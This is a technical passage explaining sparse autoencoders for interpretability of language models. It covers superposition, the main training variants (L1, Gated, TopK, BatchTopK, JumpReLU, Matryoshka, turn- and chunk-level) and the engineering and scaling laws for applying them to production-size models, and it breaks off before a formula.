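# Extracting Interpretable Features from Frontier Language Models: Evidence and Open Questions

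## How language models store concepts, and why scale was in doubt

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers attach to a much larger one, usually a language model, to break the larger network's internal activity into units that people can name. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computation inside trained models. Two groups got it working on small research models in 2023. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic had built and deployed to users.

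Such a tool is needed because engineers design a model's training process without specifying what the model will learn. After training, they can inspect every number inside the model, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

### Inside a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most current models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, each vector has 512 numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention carries information between positions in the text, so the vector for "it" can include information about the noun "it" refers to. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately.

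Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer ℓ does this:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attention_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h′_ℓ is the vector after attention adds its output. At any depth, the vector equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every possible next token.

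The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The simplest such function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. An activation is the whole list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token, in the MLP or in the residual stream.

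### Neurons that respond to several things

Researchers can try to interpret a neuron by collecting the text on which it is most active and looking for what the examples share. This sometimes works, but while some neurons are monosemantic, meaning they respond to a single concept, others are polysemantic and respond to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer, 512-neuron model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer who sees this neuron active can't tell which of the four is present, and switching it off disturbs the model's handling of all of them. This difficulty remains even though experimental access is otherwise ideal. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron at once,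 silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input.

Looking for concepts in individual coordinates makes even less sense in the residual stream. ReLU acts on each MLP neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes a special status, but nothing singles out the axes of the residual stream. One could rotate the whole space, rotate the weights that read from it to match, and the model would behave the same. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) found the individual coordinates no more interpretable than random directions.

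### Directions instead of neurons

The linear representation hypothesis offers a different unit. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space that has one axis for each number in the activation. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". If the hypothesis is right, an activation x is roughly a weighted sum:

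x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction of length 1 that belongs to one concept, and each f is the strength of that concept on the current token. Taking the dot product of x with a direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, gives the strength of that direction's concept. A neuron in the next layer does the same with its input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one reason to expect linear storage, since a later neuron can pick up a linearly stored concept in a single step.

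*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses. The strong version, that every concept has its own direction, is "almost certainly false" according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which still grants that directions approximate some concepts well. Barez and colleagues largely agree. They support the weaker claim with simple classifiers that read concepts off activations and successful attempts to change a model's behaviour by adding a single direction. They count representations that spread over several interacting subspaces as evidence against the strong version. The weaker claim is enough to make looking for directions worthwhile, though the search would presumably split a concept that lies along a curved surface into pieces, or miss it.

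### Three concepts in two dimensions

A 512-dimensional space can contain at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model that can discuss cities, tax law and C++ surely needs to represent more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

The smallest case fits on paper. Take a plane, which has two dimensions, and give three concepts directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

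d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two is cos 120° = −0.5. Now let concept 1 be present at strength 1, with the other two absent. The activation is d₁. Reading it along d₁ gives 1, which is correct, but reading it along d₂ or d₃ gives −0.5, although neither concept is there. These spurious readings are called interference. Here they are harmless, because both are negative and ReLU turns them into zeros. With more than one concept present, things get worse:

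| Concepts present | Readings along d₁, d₂, d₃ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at strength 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 at strength 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1 at strength 1, 2 at strength 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at strength 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two equally strong concepts are present together, each is read at half its strength. A weak concept is lost when it appears with a strong one, and all three together cancel out completely. The arrangement therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. Suppose each concept is present on one token in a hundred, independently of the others. Then about 3% of tokens contain at least one of the three, and about 0.03% contain two or more. So about 99% of the tokens that contain any of these concepts contain only one, which can be read exactly.

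Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements by itself. They trained a tiny network to compress five inputs of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. When the inputs were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each input was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the inputs in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their interference is positive (about 0.31) and ReLU alone does not remove it; the network learned to subtract a small constant first. An otherwise identical network without the ReLU never stored more inputs than it had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

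The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so adding dimensions makes room for many more concepts. Suppose there are m concepts, at most k are present at once, and a dot product must recover each concept's strength to within a fixed error. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and that not many fewer would work. For a given k, doubling the number of concepts therefore adds only a fixed number of dimensions, while doubling the number present at once roughly quadruples the dimensions needed.

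That proof shows that concepts could fit this way, but whether language models actually store them this way is still unsettled. Polysemantic neurons do not settle the question, because they can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron switches on for only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it switches on for two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

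*Representational Capacity* (2026) argues that the evidence is now direct, because Templeton and colleagues extracted millions of directions from Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the model has dimensions, so the directions must be nearly perpendicular. This inference seems hasty, because researchers choose how many directions a sparse autoencoder extracts, and surplus directions can cluster instead of spreading out, as Bricken and colleagues observed. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis and mention recent findings that MLP neurons are already fairly interpretable.

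### Dictionary learning and the results of 2023

If the two hypotheses are close enough to the truth, the task is to find a list of directions such that each activation in a large collection is the sum of just a few of them, each multiplied by a strength. This is dictionary learning, which neuroscientists were applying to natural images in the 1990s. Both the directions and the strengths have to be learned from the activations. This means recovering thousands of strengths from the few hundred numbers in each activation, which is possible only because nearly all the strengths are required to be zero.

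A sparse autoencoder can break an activation into directions and their strengths with little compute. Its first layer computes the strengths, and its second adds up the directions, scaled by those strengths. It is trained to rebuild the activation accurately with few units active. Each unit is a feature, and the full set is a dictionary. A concept is what a person later decides a feature stands for. Training uses no labels and no information about the model's output, so researchers can use both afterwards to check the features. Stronger algorithms were available, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover information from the activations that the model itself cannot use.

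Cunningham and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have about 70 million and 410 million parameters. To score a feature, they had GPT-4 describe it from examples and a second model use the description to predict the feature's activity on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In the early layers, the features scored clearly higher than individual coordinates and older statistical decompositions, but the lead shrank with depth and had almost vanished by the final layer. The absolute scores were not high either, and the first five features from one autoencoder ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. Some individual features were still convincing. One was active on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token.

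Bricken and colleagues split the 512 neurons of their one-layer model into 4,096 features. One of them scored features and neurons on a rubric without knowing which was which. The median for features was 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median for neurons was 0, meaning the annotator could not even form a guess. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron resembles this feature. Bricken and colleagues say they picked this example because it was easy to analyse, so the rubric scores are better evidence about the typical feature.

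### Reasons to doubt that it would scale

The first obstacle was money. Cunningham and colleagues could train an autoencoder in under an hour on one graphics processor, but Bricken and colleagues calculated that a much larger one would need about 20 billion parameters for a single MLP layer. They assumed a layer of 10,000 neurons with 100 features per neuron, or a million features, each needing 10,000 parameters to detect it and 10,000 more to write it back. Rare concepts also require a great deal of text, since an autoencoder cannot learn a feature for a concept that never appears in its training data. Bricken and colleagues thought it plausible that training the autoencoder could cost more than training the original model.

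Nobody knew how many features a dictionary should have, either. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged theirs from 512 features to 4,096 and then 16,384, the single feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) became three, and then many more. They conjectured that there is a fixed set of true features, but acknowledged that the idea of a "correct number" might not be well-posed. Checking the results was also expensive. They estimated that using a language model to simulate 100,000 features from their descriptions, over one passage of 4,096 tokens, would cost between $12,500 and $25,000.

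Large models might also compute differently from small ones. "Towards Monosemanticity" notes that a feature in a one-layer model acts almost linearly on the output, which makes linear features more likely there and the findings less likely to carry over to deeper models. The Pythia results offered some reassurance, except for the weak scores in the last layers. Templeton and colleagues write that, before their own attempt, it was an open question whether the method would work on large models, and that the possible barrier was either engineering or something more fundamental about those models.

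### What counts as success

"It works on a production model" could mean several things, and in 2023 it was already becoming clear that one could be true without another. The simplest meaning is that the features are interpretable, so someone can correctly describe when each is active. This alone would not show that the model uses them, because an autoencoder trained only on activations might be picking up patterns in the text. To show that the model uses a feature, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes as the description predicts, as in the apostrophe example.

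The early dictionaries also did poorly on completeness, meaning how much of the model's computation their features capture. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose from 25 to 40. In the one-layer model, 4,096 features preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to prediction, and 131,072 features preserved 94.5%.

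Features may be the model's own units or just a convenient description of it. Bricken and colleagues took no position on this, but they found that a second model, trained from a different random start, yielded many similar features. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues found that accuracy changed smoothly as they varied the pressure for sparsity, with no kink to mark one setting as the right one. They took this as some evidence against a single correct decomposition.

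Usefulness is the hardest to infer from the rest. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, lists utility separately from recoverability and interpretability. This makes sense because a dictionary of readable features that demonstrably affect the output could still be worse at detecting one particular thing than a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations.

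## How a sparse autoencoder is trained

Before training, researchers run a large amount of text through the language model, save the activation for each token at one point in the network, and shuffle the saved activations. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout. The autoencoder processes the activations in batches, and after each batch an optimiser adjusts the autoencoder's weights slightly to lower a score called the loss.

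### One training step

Templeton and colleagues first multiplied every activation from Claude 3 Sonnet by a single constant, chosen so that the average squared length of an activation equals D, the number of entries in it. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the same team gives a fuller recipe and explains that this scaling makes a given sparsity setting mean the same thing for models of different sizes.

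The encoder turns the scaled activation x into a list of strengths, one for each feature:

f_i(x) = ReLU(W_i^enc · x + b_i^enc)

W_i^enc is a list of D learned weights, and the dot product measures how well the activation matches it. The learned offset b_i^enc is a single number. If it is negative, the match has to reach a certain level before the feature becomes active at all. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

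x̂ = b^dec + Σ_i f_i(x) W_i^dec

W_i^dec is the direction that feature i contributes, and b^dec is a constant vector that the decoder adds for every token. The last stage is the loss, averaged over the batch:

L = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖W_i^dec‖ ]

Double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the total strength of the active features.

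For example, suppose the encoder and decoder both use the previous section's three directions, 120 degrees apart, with all offsets at zero, and let x = (2, 0). ReLU again removes the interference, leaving strengths of 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0), which equals x. The loss is still 2λ because the penalty applies even to a perfect reconstruction.

The training penalty uses the total strength of the active features as a stand-in for their number, because total strength changes smoothly as the weights change. Penalising the number itself would match the meaning of sparsity more directly, but that number usually stays the same when a weight changes slightly, so it gives the optimiser no gradient to follow.

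The penalty includes the decoder length ‖W_i^dec‖ because total strength can also fall without any gain in sparsity. Without that factor, halving every strength and doubling every decoder vector would leave the reconstruction unchanged but halve the penalty, and the optimiser could repeat this until the penalty was close to zero. Bricken and colleagues prevented this in 2023 by holding every decoder vector at length 1. Multiplying each strength by the decoder length also prevents it, because their product stays constant under such rescaling, and it lets the lengths vary during training. Anthropic believed this was the most important change it had made to the 2023 method. After training, the team rescales each decoder vector to length 1 and multiplies the feature's strength by the old length.

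A typical run in that recipe takes 200,000 steps with 2,048 or 4,096 activations in each, or roughly 400 to 800 million in all. The penalty starts at zero and climbs to its full value over the first 5% of steps, with λ = 5 as the usual setting. Results for a small four-layer model, with 131,072 features on the residual stream, show what λ controls:

| λ | Average active features (L0) | Normalised squared error | Prediction performance kept |
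|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 0.10 | 96% |
| 5 | 33 | 0.16 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.25 | 84% |

Choosing a row is a judgement call, because the mathematics does not determine which one is right. Anthropic's researchers say they choose the λ that gives the most useful features for later analysis.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty has a side effect that shows up with a single feature and a single number. Let x be the true strength of a concept, f the strength the autoencoder assigns, and the decoder length 1. The loss is

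(x − f)² + λf

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives −2(x − f) + λ = 0, so f = x − λ/2. With x = 2 and λ = 1, the feature's value is 1.5. The loss is then 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, lower than the loss of 2 at the accurate value, f = 2. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage. Every active feature loses the same amount, so weak features shrink most in proportion. With λ = 1, a true strength of 1 becomes 0.5, while 10 becomes 9.5. The useful effect of the penalty is that it sets any feature with a true strength below λ/2 to zero.

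A flat penalty λ for each active feature, whatever its strength, would avoid this problem. The loss would be lowest either at f = x, where it equals λ, or at f = 0, where it equals x². The feature should therefore be active, at its full value x, whenever x² is greater than λ. With x = 2 and λ = 1, this gives f = 2. Most of the variants that appeared in 2024 approximate this behaviour, even though the number of active features is hard to optimise directly.

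Shrinkage is easy to find in real autoencoders. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) froze the decoder and the choice of active features, then searched for the feature strengths that gave the best reconstruction. For autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty, these strengths were higher on average than the ones the encoder had produced.

### Gates, budgets and thresholds

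*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Gated SAE, which splits the encoder into two parts. The gate outputs 1 or 0 to mark each feature as active or inactive, the other part estimates the feature's strength, and the encoder multiplies the two outputs. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate. Both parts use the same encoder directions, so the design adds only two parameters per feature. Because the gate's 1-or-0 output provides no gradient for training, the method penalises the gate's raw values before they are converted to 1 or 0, and adds a second reconstruction task that uses those raw values.

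That second task makes each training step take about 50% more compute, so ordinary autoencoders got 50% more features in the comparison to make up for it. At many sites in models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs still needed about half as many active features as ordinary autoencoders for the same quality. Human raters who did not know which autoencoder a feature came from found no clear difference in interpretability between the two kinds.

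Removing shrinkage explains little of this gap. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues corrected only the strengths in a trained ordinary autoencoder, the shrinkage went away but most of the gap remained. The L1 penalty apparently also leads to worse directions, which correcting the strengths afterwards can't fix.

TopK SAEs, the design that Gao and colleagues used on GPT-4, drop the penalty altogether. The encoder computes its raw values, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

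f(x) = TopK(W^enc (x − b^dec))

A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k strongest features for each token, so its loss is just the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². The researcher sets L0, the number of active features per token, directly by choosing k. In the test for shrinkage, feature strengths did not drift upward. The drawback is that a simple token gets as many features as a complicated one, which Gao and colleagues themselves call probably suboptimal. A feature must also rank among the top k to be active, so it can be active on one sentence and missing from a paraphrase.

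TopK autoencoders also become tuned to the k used in training. Allowing a few more active features afterward improves the reconstruction slightly, but allowing many more makes it much worse. Training with both k and 4k active features fixes this, but slightly reduces quality at k.

Features can still go dead without a penalty, because training doesn't correct a feature that never makes the top k. To fix this, an extra loss term trains the strongest of the currently dead features to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed.

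Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, loosened the budget by sharing it. For a batch of n tokens, the encoder keeps the n × k largest values wherever they fall. Some invented raw values for two tokens, each with four candidate features, show the difference:

| Rule | Token A: 5, 4, 3.5, 0.2 | Token B: 3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | keeps all four | keeps all four |
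| TopK, k = 2 | 5, 4 | 3, 0.3 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 5, 4, 3.5 | 3 |
| Fixed threshold of 1 | 5, 4, 3.5 | 3 |

TopK discards a strong value on token A and keeps a weak one on token B. BatchTopK also keeps four values in total, but it chooses the largest across the whole batch. In a real run on GPT-2 Small, it used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few features were the beginning-of-text marker, which carries hardly any information.

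Because of this sharing, whether a feature is active on one token depends on what else is in the batch. After training, the autoencoder switches to a fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest values that were kept in past batches. Barez and colleagues note that this makes each input's features independent of the other inputs in the batch.

JumpReLU SAEs use thresholds from the start, with a separate learned one for each feature. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained these SAEs with a true count penalty, which adds λ to the loss for each active feature, as in the one-dimensional example. This penalty has no usable slope on a single token, but the average loss over many tokens changes smoothly as a threshold moves, so they used the slope of the average. Raising a threshold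 slightly switches the feature off on the few tokens where its value was just above the threshold. The training procedure uses tokens in a narrow window around the threshold, and raises the threshold if switching the feature off on them would reduce the penalty by more than it would increase the reconstruction error.

JumpReLU needs no sorting and no second reconstruction, so a training step takes less compute than with TopK or Gated SAEs. However, researchers can't set L0 directly, so they have to train several autoencoders with different values of λ and see what L0 each one reaches. JumpReLU and TopK also produce more features that are active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do. These features tend to be harder to interpret, although they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary with about 131,000 features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a large release of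 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, addressed both problems. It penalised the distance from a target L0 instead of L0 itself, and added a penalty on very frequent features that eliminated those active on over 10% of tokens.

It is hard to say which of these is best, as each group reports its own method at or near the top. Gao and colleagues found TopK ahead overall. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU equal to TopK or slightly better on Gemma 2 9B. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at the smallest budget, 16 features.

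It is more certain that all of these methods outperform the plain L1 penalty. Anthropic, which had not proposed any of them, confirmed this for Gated and TopK SAEs and found the two about equal. By the time of its *Circuits Updates* (2025), Anthropic had switched to JumpReLU, with a penalty that levels off as a feature gets stronger and so behaves much like a count of active features.

### Nested dictionaries

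Gates and thresholds change how features become active. Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian dolls, change what the features have to accomplish. The researcher picks a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m_n, where the last is the whole dictionary, and the loss adds up one reconstruction error for each:

L = Σ_j ‖x − x̂(first m_j features only)‖² + sparsity terms

A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input using nested sets of features. If the sets contain 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 features, the first 1,000 must produce a passable reconstruction on their own, as must the first 10,000 and the full 100,000. This encourages the earlier features to represent general concepts and the later ones to represent details. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents the method as a way to reduce feature absorption, in which a more specific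 feature activates in place of a general one.

The extra reconstructions add computation to every training step and limit how far the early features can specialise. The loss in reconstruction accuracy seems modest. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka autoencoders remain competitive on Gemma-2-2B in SAEBench, a standard set of tests, but do not fully solve the problems they target. McDougall and colleagues adopted Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2.

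### Features for whole passages

All of these designs describe one token at a time. With 128 active features per token, a 300-token reply yields 38,400 feature readings, and many of them concern syntax or particular words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives this as the practical reason for an Anthropic Fellows project that June. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation and trained an otherwise ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder to rebuild the average:

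x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) / T

Averaging mostly cancels out what is specific to individual tokens, while topic, style and tone remain. The 300-token reply now gets about 128 features in total.

Der and colleagues trained on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, using a public collection of a million conversations. In one example, the model gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, but the correct answer is 88. The token-level features concern digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged features include one for incorrect answers to such puzzles. Der and colleagues picked this example by hand, so the larger comparisons matter more.

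In one of those tests, a Claude model was given a list of feature descriptions and had to pick the matching text from ten. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with the best token-level lists and 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged ones, presumably because token-level descriptions often reveal specific words in the text. In another test, the judge was given a structured summary of the turn and had to choose the list that described it more completely. It chose the turn-averaged list over the same token-level lists 79.7% of the time.

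The second result depends on how the judge was set up. In one set-up, the researchers wrote the beginning of the judge's answer for it, a common way to get tidy output. Turn-averaged features then won 49.1% of comparisons overall, which is about chance. In three other set-ups, they won between 63% and 83%. They also scored higher on a separate measure based on text similarity, 0.663 to 0.617. The advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

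Averaging also permanently discards information. On single tokens, the turn-averaged autoencoder had a normalised error of 1.80, worse than the error of 1 from a reconstruction of all zeros. Der and colleagues tried a nested version in which half the features reconstruct the average and the full set reconstructs each token. Both of its errors were close to those of the specialised autoencoders, but its feature lists were less complete in most comparisons, so reconstructing the average well evidently did not guarantee a good description of the turn.

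*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) extended the idea from conversations to ordinary text. It split documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and compared different training targets. A Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average activation of its own chunk. A Cross-Chunk SAE uses one chunk to predict the average activation of the next, which the language model has processed separately. Since neighbouring passages tend to share a subject but not their exact words, the features should learn to track the subject. A Joint-Chunk SAE is trained on both targets.

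The tests used Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and each autoencoder had 65,536 features and was trained on a billion tokens of text. In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk features represented a stable concept that no simple surface rule could explain, compared with 17.2% of the token-level BatchTopK features.

Wang and colleagues also looked for features that detect backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another. A token-level design did best on the original passages. But after the researchers removed giveaway words such as "wait", the token-level features detected under 5% of the passages, while the Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66%.

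Cross-Chunk features were best at finding another passage from the same document when the two shared few words. The right passage was among the top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the strongest token-level method. This result is partly expected, because Cross-Chunk training teaches the features to predict one passage from another in the same document. The backtracking result is better evidence that chunk-level features capture meaning, since nothing in the training objective resembles that test.

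### Where to attach the autoencoder

An autoencoder can reconstruct the output of attention, the output of an MLP or the residual stream at any layer. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. It has fewer entries than the MLP's layer of neurons, so training takes less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to hold the most abstract concepts. They also hoped to avoid problems with concepts that a model builds up over several layers. The residual stream contains the sum of the contributions so far, while an MLP's output contains only one layer's contribution. Gao and colleagues chose a later layer, five sixths of the way through GPT-4, because they wanted one that held many concepts but was not yet specialized for predicting the next token.

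For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained autoencoders at all three sites in every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, so the sites can be compared directly. The reconstructions missed about the same share of the variation at each site. But putting the reconstruction back into the model consistently hurt its predictions more at the residual stream, probably because an error there affects everything the later layers receive, while an error in one MLP's output affects only one of the terms added to the stream.

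A crosscoder is an autoencoder trained on the joined activations of several layers, so a concept that persists through the model can have one feature instead of a near-copy at each layer. In the Gemma version, each feature reads from one layer and helps rebuild that layer and the later ones. The number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues kept this manageable by starting from finished single-layer autoencoders and limiting each crosscoder to four layers. They covered every layer at once only for the two smallest models, and only with a type of transcoder, which imitates the MLPs' computation.

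## Dictionaries trained on production-size models

The training recipe stays the same when the language model is a thousand times larger, but the activation vectors are longer, the dictionary needs more features, and learning those features takes more text. Each of these increases the compute required, and much of the work on the first large runs was engineering to limit that increase.

### Collecting the activations

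A single activation takes up little space, but billions of them fill many terabytes. In the one-layer model of "Towards Monosemanticity", each activation was 512 numbers, or about one kilobyte. The team had 100 billion of them by the time of that paper, or 100 terabytes in total, according to Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. Larger models also have longer activations. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, collected three billion activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. These filled about 33 terabytes even after compression, or 11 kilobytes each, according to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*.

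Running Kimi over three billion tokens would take about a year at 100 tokens per second, which Goodfire treats as a naive speed. Goodfire sped this up by modifying an inference server, which is software that companies use to run a model for many users at once. A model can process existing text much faster than it can generate new text, because it can process all the tokens in a passage together. Goodfire therefore prepared all the text in advance, so Kimi didn't have to generate any.

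The server joins unrelated documents into one batch and cuts long ones into pieces, so Goodfire had to record which token each activation belonged to. It also splits the model's weights across eight processors, each of which computes only part of a layer's result, so Goodfire copied the residual stream just after the MLP's update, when the processors have combined their parts. A separate process wrote the copies to disk so that slow disks would not hold up the model. One eight-processor machine handled 14,000 tokens per second, and ten machines finished in about six hours.

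The activations must then be shuffled, because an autoencoder that received them in their original order could learn patterns that come only from the order. Shuffling is easy when the data fit in memory, but 100 terabytes do not. Anthropic first had each of many machines read the entire data set and write out its own share of the shuffled result, which eventually took days. Its later method works in passes. In the first pass, each machine reads one slice of the data, shuffles it, and divides it among, say, 100 files. The first files from all the machines make up the first hundredth of the final order, the second files the next hundredth, and so on. This leaves 100 separate shuffles, each a hundredth of the original size, which another pass can divide in the same way. With 100 gigabytes of memory per machine, three passes are enough for a petabyte.

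Researchers handle more data after training, when they collect example text for each feature. Anthropic searched 100 million tokens for the strongest examples of each of millions of features, plus a larger random sample. These examples are scattered across the data set, so the team added a pass that regroups the saved activations by feature before the machines read them.

### What a larger dictionary costs

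For every token, the encoder compares the activation with every feature in the dictionary. Training compute is therefore proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, if activation and batch sizes stay the same. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, so training it for the same number of steps would take 32 times as much compute.

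Large autoencoders also strain memory. The weights of Gao and colleagues' 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4 do not fit on one processor, so they split it into 512 parts. Each part finds its own strongest features, and the parts then exchange values to determine which k are strongest overall. This communication is a smaller share of the work when each training step covers more tokens, so Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens, at least 32 times as many as in Anthropic's recipe.

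Sparsity can in theory cut the training compute to as little as a sixth. With only k features active, the decoder adds up just k directions, and most of the calculations for updating the weights shrink in the same way. Only the encoder's initial comparison still involves every feature. Gao and colleagues write that a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest sizes.

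### Dividing a compute budget

With a fixed amount of compute, a team can train many features briefly or fewer features for longer. Templeton and colleagues chose a balance using scaling laws, which are curves fitted to smaller runs and extended to larger ones. They trained autoencoders with many combinations of feature count and training steps, kept the other settings fixed, and recorded the lowest training loss for each amount of compute.

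The lowest loss fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied it by about the same factor. The best number of features and the best number of steps also grew as power laws, with features growing somewhat faster. For example, if the best number of features grew as C^0.55 and the best number of steps as C^0.45, where C is compute and the exponents are invented, a hundred times more compute would call for 12.6 times as many features and 7.9 times as many steps. Templeton and colleagues used their real curves to set the length of the 34-million-feature run. They also extrapolated the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights and had to fall as compute grew.

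All of this assumes that a lower loss means a better dictionary. Anthropic, which had first tried the approach on a four-layer model, describes cases where the loss doesn't reflect important differences between dictionaries. In one, halving the number of features and training for twice as long took the same compute and changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1%, but the number of active features fell by 30%. Anthropic also warns that the link between loss and useful features might not hold at a large enough scale.

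### The curves for GPT-4

TopK fixes the number of active features, so Gao and colleagues only had to track the reconstruction error. They normalised it so that always returning the average activation scores 1 and a perfect reconstruction scores 0. The variance explained is then 1 minus this error. For the best autoencoder at each compute budget, Gao and colleagues fitted this curve:

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

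C is the autoencoder's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The formula gives an error of 0.41 when C is a billionth and 0.24 when C is a hundred-thousandth, which is roughly the range of the paper's runs. Because the exponent is small, the error falls slowly as compute increases. Using ten times as much compute removes about 18% of the error above 0.09, and halving that part takes nearly 4,000 times as much.

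At C = 1, which is far beyond any actual run, the formula still predicts an error of about 0.15. Bricken and colleagues had worried that an autoencoder might take more compute to train than the model. This extrapolation suggests that the worry was unfounded if explaining 76% of the variance is enough, but about right if the target is well above 85%.

The lowest reconstruction error for a given compute budget usually comes from an autoencoder that is still improving when training stops. Gao and colleagues cared more about the features than the reconstructions, so they also trained autoencoders until the error levelled off. For GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. Doubling the dictionary therefore takes about 1.6 times as many tokens and about 3.1 times as much compute. They point out that this trend must eventually break. The number of tokens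 grows more slowly than the number of features, so with k fixed, each feature is active on fewer and fewer tokens during training.

For these fully trained autoencoders, the error depends on both n and k. With the constants rounded, their formula is:

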